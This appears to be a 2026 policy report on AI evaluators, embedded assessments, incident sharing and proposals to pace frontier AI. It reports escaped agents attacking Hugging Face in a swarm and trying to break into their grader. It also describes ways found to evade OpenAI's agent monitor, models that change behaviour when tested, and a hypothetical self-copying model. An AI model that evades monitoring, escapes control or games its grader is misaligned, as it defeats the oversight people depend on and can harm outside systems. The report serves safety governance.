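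## How do outside evaluators and shared research connect the other measures?

Several groups can act on an outside evaluator's finding about an AI company, just as the manufacturer, the regulator and every airline that flies the same model can act on a single air crash report. The public can use the finding to check the company's promises, a regulator can use it as a reason to step in, and rival developers can use it to confirm that they are not alone in holding back.

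Some invented figures show how the reassurance could work. In the assurance game, a developer does best to hold back only if it thinks its rival more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it starts at 60 per cent, and an evaluator then reports that the rival is holding back. The evaluator gives that report 90 per cent of the time when it is true, and 30 per cent of the time when the rival is secretly racing. The developer should now put the chance at

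(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

which is enough for it to hold back. But if the rival had so much influence that it would get a clean report 80 per cent of the time while racing, the figure would be only 63 per cent, and the developer would race. The evaluator can miss up to about two-thirds of violations in this example and still reassure. An unfavourable report would have the opposite effect, even if it was mistaken.

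### From a test to a decision

A finding by outside evaluators seems to have led OpenAI to monitor more of its model training. OpenAI has an automated system that watches the AI agents working inside the company. One employee of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat it. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. METR published the results in October 2026. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has also provisionally agreed to another test by METR.

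The attack on Hugging Face that summer had given OpenAI other reasons to improve its monitoring, so METR's test may not have been the only cause of the improvement. The finding was also useful outside OpenAI, because any regulator who read it would know to ask other companies whether they monitor training.

A second finding concerned how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that it let METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2 times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure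 above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR also made its own estimate, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised METR's staff, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI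 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be less informative about messier work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR could share these conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives this reason some support, because teams in it can become less careful when they know more about one another's capabilities. But AP (2026)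 reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, so rivals learned the conclusion most likely to alarm them. Independent researchers could not check how METR had reached it.

The estimate was also too uncertain to determine what anyone should do. If a company has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles the speed of its research, it can argue from a range of 1.3 to 3 that this has not happened yet. METR could publish its doubts, but Anthropic still had the authority to decide.

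### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, for three reasons. A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, for example by sabotaging its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model does not examine. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught them.

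An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with employee-like access. Amodei called for such evaluators in September 2026, as part of a wider plan to slow frontier development, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors see a bank's records and talk to its staff while the bank is still making decisions. They also work for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas an outside evaluator such as METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

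Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the contents. Anthropic's redaction rights are narrower than they were for the November assessment, when it could redact anything not already public.

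OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). The table compares the five arrangements. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
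|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | models, safety practices and incidents | similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | no veto, but redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models could secretly work against their developers | selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints and records from that run | independent, with possible redactions and delays |
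| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | results for released models only, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | model internals | some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether they can see anything the agreement doesn't cover. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes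 the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

Evaluators have won the right to describe what they could not see or publish, an important concession from both companies. Transluce will list the access it requested and OpenAI's answers, and it can say if OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". This disclosure makes it harder for a company to refuse requests, because readers can draw their own conclusions from a refusal. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with oversight of the company will see what the public cannot. Transluce can also take complaints to the committee.

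All these arrangements depend on the company's continued consent. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may therefore be reluctant to offend the company, even if the company never interferes.

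### How independent are the evaluators?

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to financial auditors. Those standards would be hard to meet at present, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked with one another.

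Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also provides embedded evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view.

Companies also choose who examines them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company that can turn down one examiner and invite another has some control over the result, even if each examiner is honest.

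Publication rights were another source of conflict. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies then sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, but a fact about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger.

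Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues that such checks remain under company control until the standards behind them are public. Without a public standard, the company and its evaluator decide between themselves what to test and how much risk is too much. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. That should help readers judge how freely Transluce could work, but not whether a model is safe enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis that depends on redacted data.

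Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can do so. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over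 AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research also bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. This protects the company from gossip and error, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

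### What is missing when each company plans alone

When an evaluator finds a serious failure, others have to know how to respond. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they mostly do not. Company frameworks concentrate on preventing failures, with tests and thresholds that govern one company's decisions. They offer little guidance on how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should respond together when prevention fails. These groups have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross several fields, no agreed way to raise the alarm, and no knowledge of what the others would do.

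One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Suppose the developer plans to ask a cloud provider to shut down the copy, the cloud provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait for the developer's assessment. An auditor who read only one of these plans might find it sensible, but together they would leave the copy running.

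Mengesha explains the gap as a public-goods problem. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for emergencies, but that company bears the cost. Vague plans also give managers more freedom when negotiating with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, players who did not know the location of a catastrophic threshold stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration could have a similar effect on developers who might otherwise slow down.

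The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and test them in exercises. Access could be restricted so that a company's plan did not help attackers or competitors. Mengesha draws on existing systems such as the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain threats within a fixed time, and the international scale for nuclear incidents, which gives officials common terms before an accident happens.

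A developer could easily file a plan it has no intention of following. Mengesha therefore suggests that developers post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. The bonds would work like the penalty on a lone racer. This is one of the clearer cases in which two measures would strengthen each other, because the bonds would need evaluators to establish that a trigger had occurred, and the evaluators' findings would matter more if money depended on them.

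The registry is still a proposal, and Mengesha warns that it could fail if the panel chooses the wrong scenarios, if companies influence the choice, or if people mistake a well-written plan for readiness. Mengesha does not expect a global version soon and recommends starting with domestic registries or agreements between a few countries or companies, using procedures that could later be combined.

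### What scientists and policymakers need from each other

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Its contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Many priorities in this research agenda are tools that policymakers lack, such as tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and clear thresholds for unacceptable risk. Policymakers also need ways to measure how far companies have automated their own research, and to check the AI systems that now supervise other AI systems.

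Scientists need independent testers to have secure access to models. They also need incident reports, funding for research that competition does not reward, and someone to make companies use the results. The Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and concludes that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Its contributors found AI auditing "still immature", so regulators have reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of safety.

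Regulators cannot write a precise rule without a reliable measurement, and researchers often cannot develop that measurement without data that companies would release only if a rule required it. Progress could stall while each waits for the other. A modest reporting requirement might be enough to start with, as the first weak limits on CFCs were.

The Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by cooperating. It cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Some safety tests, risk thresholds and verification methods for AI may also be areas of mutual interest. In 2025 the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests. Such exchanges probably work best for tests that show how a model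 misbehaves without revealing how its developer made it capable.

### Sharing incidents between companies

AI companies now publish some of their own failures, but often late. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Agents from both companies had caused trouble on outside systems, so an early private warning from one company might have helped the other, just as TWA might have benefited from the warning United gave only to its own pilots.

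Suppose each of five developers has one serious incident a year. Reporting an incident does that developer 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and legal trouble, and spares each of the other four 1 unit. A developer that reports alone is worse off by 3, but if all five report, each avoids 4 units of harm because of the others' reports and comes out ahead by 1. If a confidential channel reduced the harm from reporting to 1, each would come out ahead by 3. Each developer would still do best to read the others' reports and keep quiet about its own incidents, so the arrangement would need a way to detect unreported incidents. Embedded evaluators could provide one, since Amodei's proposal has them report incidents as well as check commitments.

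Evaluators who work with several companies can also notice when the same weakness recurs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR separately tested the systems that monitor such agents at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities in both.

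This experience also makes evaluators a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. According to Reuters, one precaution under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make it harder for secrets to leak, but evaluators who saw a failure at one company would be less able to recognise it at the next.

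## What did AI companies agree to in 2026, and how much has it slowed them?

An evaluator can confirm that a company is holding back only if someone has defined what holding back means. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss this as "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. By early December several of their leaders had endorsed the idea, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published data on their own progress, but the companies had not agreed on a limit.

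### The June paper and the employees' letter

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement. It reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the paper warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

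Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued a wrong approach, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, this is evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's. The paper argues that development would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions, because people who hand over everything else to it can direct far more work.

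Anthropic concluded that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American. Fortune ran an article on this by Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, under a headline that presented it as a call for a global pause. An option to pause is a more modest request but still a demanding one, because companies would need a way to check that their rivals had paused too.

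Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a simpler proposal in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog in June. He suggested that whichever company has the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He said this would keep the frontier from advancing, although a rival could presumably use the model to build a better one. Howard does not want AI to slow down. He was criticizing Anthropic for wanting a slowdown while still using its best model to develop the next one.

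In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", rather than for an immediate slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested that it might be better to start with US regulation, without waiting for other countries.

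### The attack on Hugging Face

That same month, OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents it was testing. Hundreds of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days, according to a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

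Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the agents' behavior alarmed people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Hundreds of agents helping one another cheat on a test are much harder to stop than one agent cheating alone, which is a familiar problem.

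Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is based on a single incident and assumes that capabilities will grow much faster than alignment improves. However, Amodei writes that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem was probably not limited to OpenAI.

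### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Besides the attack, one of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had seen little point in the slowdown that some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying alignment in them, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

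His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

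The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises to slow down. Governments have to help with the second step partly because a competition regulator may see companies that agree to develop their products more slowly as a cartel.

The connection between the second and third steps is looser. If American companies already obeyed a limit, the United States could offer China a matching one and would have tested ways of checking compliance. But China might prefer to catch up while its rivals held back. Amodei relies on the American lead and continued controls on chip exports to keep this risk acceptable. An agreement with China would make American limits easier to maintain, since fear of China is one of the main arguments against them. The two steps could therefore reinforce each other, but American companies might have to go first without knowing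 whether China would respond. Amodei says the steps need not follow strictly in order.

### What rival chiefs endorsed

The essay came out a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by 16 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other industry leaders had all said that AI development needed to slow down, but these statements did not commit them to any particular speed.

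Altman went further on some points, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman therefore clearly supported Amodei's first step and the part of the second about standards. Supporting standards does not imply supporting a limit on the rate of progress, because a company can meet a safety standard and still go as fast as it likes.

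David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that companies need no permission to slow down. He has a point. Soon afterwards, in September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost", which is its main argument for shared rules. Constantin reports that the company expects cautious developers to fall behind without them. Companies may still need permission to agree on a common speed with their competitors, and Amodei's second step depends on such an agreement.

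Sandra Wachter, who studies the regulation of technology at Oxford, doubts that this coordination is realistic. ABC News lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump, whose administration does not want to lose the US lead over China. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so that year while it continued its safety work. China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

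The companies have since done some of what they promised. Both let evaluators in during the autumn, and both published data they had kept secret. But one company could start either step alone and hope the other would follow. A shared limit is harder because neither would want to obey it alone, and Wachter's doubts about such a limit have so far proved justified.

### The legal waiting period

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles that a law might contain: requirements to assess risk; testing and auditing; embedded evaluators; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would produce information, and the last two would require companies to act on it. He uses "full" to mean that AI develops each new generation of AI without people taking part in the process or understanding it.

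Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, leaving American states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both conditions. He is less convinced by Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small. He thinks this is largely true of today's systems, but that Amodei asserts it about more powerful ones without arguing for it.

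The speed limit is a waiting period. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, developers would not be allowed to use a markedly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the period. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary version that lasts 14 days from the end of training. Amodei accepts that this is much shorter, but says it is enough to prevent the fastest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as it exists. The waiting period is a temporary version of what Howard suggested in June, without the offer of access to everyone else.

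A simple model shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose that building the next model would take W days with the help of the old one, and that the new one makes the work go k times as fast. Without a waiting period, the next model takes W/k days. With a waiting period of w days, the developer works at the old speed for w days and then at the new speed, so the next model takes

w + (W − w)/k

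days. The delay is the difference between the two, which is

w(1 − 1/k)

This gives the following delays for each generation of models, provided that the old model could not finish the job during the waiting period:

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
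| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows a developer little while each model is only slightly better than the last, and more as self-improvement speeds up. This is useful because nobody has to decide when the danger has begun. In the extreme case, where a new model could build its successor almost at once, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Laws and treaties could not keep up with 26 generations a year, and human researchers might not either.

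The waiting period would also be more credible with embedded evaluators, who could look at what a company was using its newest model for.

### How much time has this bought?

Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

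In December the AI Futures Project's forecasters modelled the effect of this delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. It may seem odd that six weeks should shrink so much, but some invented figures show how it could happen. Suppose Anthropic accounts for a third of the whole industry's progress towards those capabilities, and the research it does while it waits later makes up for four-fifths of the lost time. The six weeks, or 42 days, then become

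42 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 2.8 days

If every frontier developer had delayed its training in the same way, the slowdown would have been 8.4 days. If they had also stopped the research that makes up for lost time, it would have been the full 42 days. On these assumptions, that is 15 times the slowdown from Anthropic's delay, which is the strongest argument for coordination. It is still far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

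Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, objects that slowing AI development is not the same as stopping it. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

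Whether a slowdown is enough depends on how long safety work will take. Suppose researchers need two more years to find a reliable method of alignment, and dangerous systems are one year away. Cutting the pace by a third would delay those systems only to 18 months from now, still too soon. Halving it would be just enough. Nobody can currently say how long the work will take, so no fixed reduction in speed guarantees that it will finish in time. A halt until the work is done would guarantee this, but only if everyone observed it.

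### How fast is the frontier moving?

A six-week delay also matters more when progress is fast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides the best public evidence of how fast it is. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that developers use it to set common limits.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. If it gave the correct fragment a probability of p, its loss at that point is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. OpenAI tests its models on its private code, which it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about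 2.7). Once loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects the next important capabilities to appear at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

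There are several reasons to be cautious about the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is short. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments, which may make the older figures hard to compare with later ones. But that change came with GPT-4o, long before the acceleration, so it can't fully explain the acceleration.

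More importantly, a model can become much more useful without a similar improvement in loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 was far better than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, but had almost the same loss. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean that capabilities are growing seven times as fast. METR's other estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, may be a better guide to the overall change.

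The acceleration began seven months before Amodei's first essay, so it is not evidence that the September promises failed, though it does show how fast the companies were moving when they made them. There is also little sign of a pause afterwards. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The last scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

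### How OpenAI and Anthropic would set a limit

Anthropic answered OpenAI on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he was "responding in kind". The exchange took 12 days and needed no law or treaty, and it is a small example of one company's openness encouraging another's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, says Anthropic intends to share further data with OpenAI and others.

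Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing more about where rivals stand can make teams less careful.

Kaplan welcomes the data but thinks loss makes a poor limit on its own. It ignores the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers could also shift the number by changing how they train a model or lay out the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He supports this with scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

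| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Another of Anthropic's founders, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

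Kaplan proposes combining a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. Together these cover much more of what matters than loss does, but each has problems. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was very uncertain, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Loss is simple to calculate once people have agreed which text to use. Since the measures can fail for different reasons, a limit that applied when any of them reached a threshold would be harder to get around than one based on loss alone.

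The companies also differ over when to slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, however long that took, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed day unless a regulator extends it, whether or not anyone has learned how to make the model safe. Requiring safeguards gives better protection if somebody trustworthy decides when a company has met the requirement. If the company decides for itself, a fixed period may be safer, because outsiders can at least check that the company waited.

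OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the plan would require proof of safety before each advance, but it will remain a fair description until someone names a threshold. The companies' figures cannot yet be used to set one, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and a loss of 0.70 at one is not equivalent to 0.70 at the other.

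## What have governments added, and do the pieces fit together?

OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle agree to limit how fast they develop AI, but a third developer could ignore the limit and overtake them both. A government can bind companies that would never volunteer. It can also fine a company that breaks a rule, whereas a rival can usually retaliate only by speeding up its own development. Governments can also reduce the legal risk of cooperation between competitors. In the United States, for example, the Department of Justice can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a joint plan, although only Congress can exempt them from competition law. Governments also control choke points, such as exports of advanced chips.

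In 2026 the US government used export controls once to force AI models off the market, but otherwise relied mostly on promises. California and the European Union have laws with penalties.

### Early access and export controls

In early June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), developers may submit an unreleased model for testing up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licences, and FAS calls it "a textbook example of soft law".

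On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Trump took this power in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

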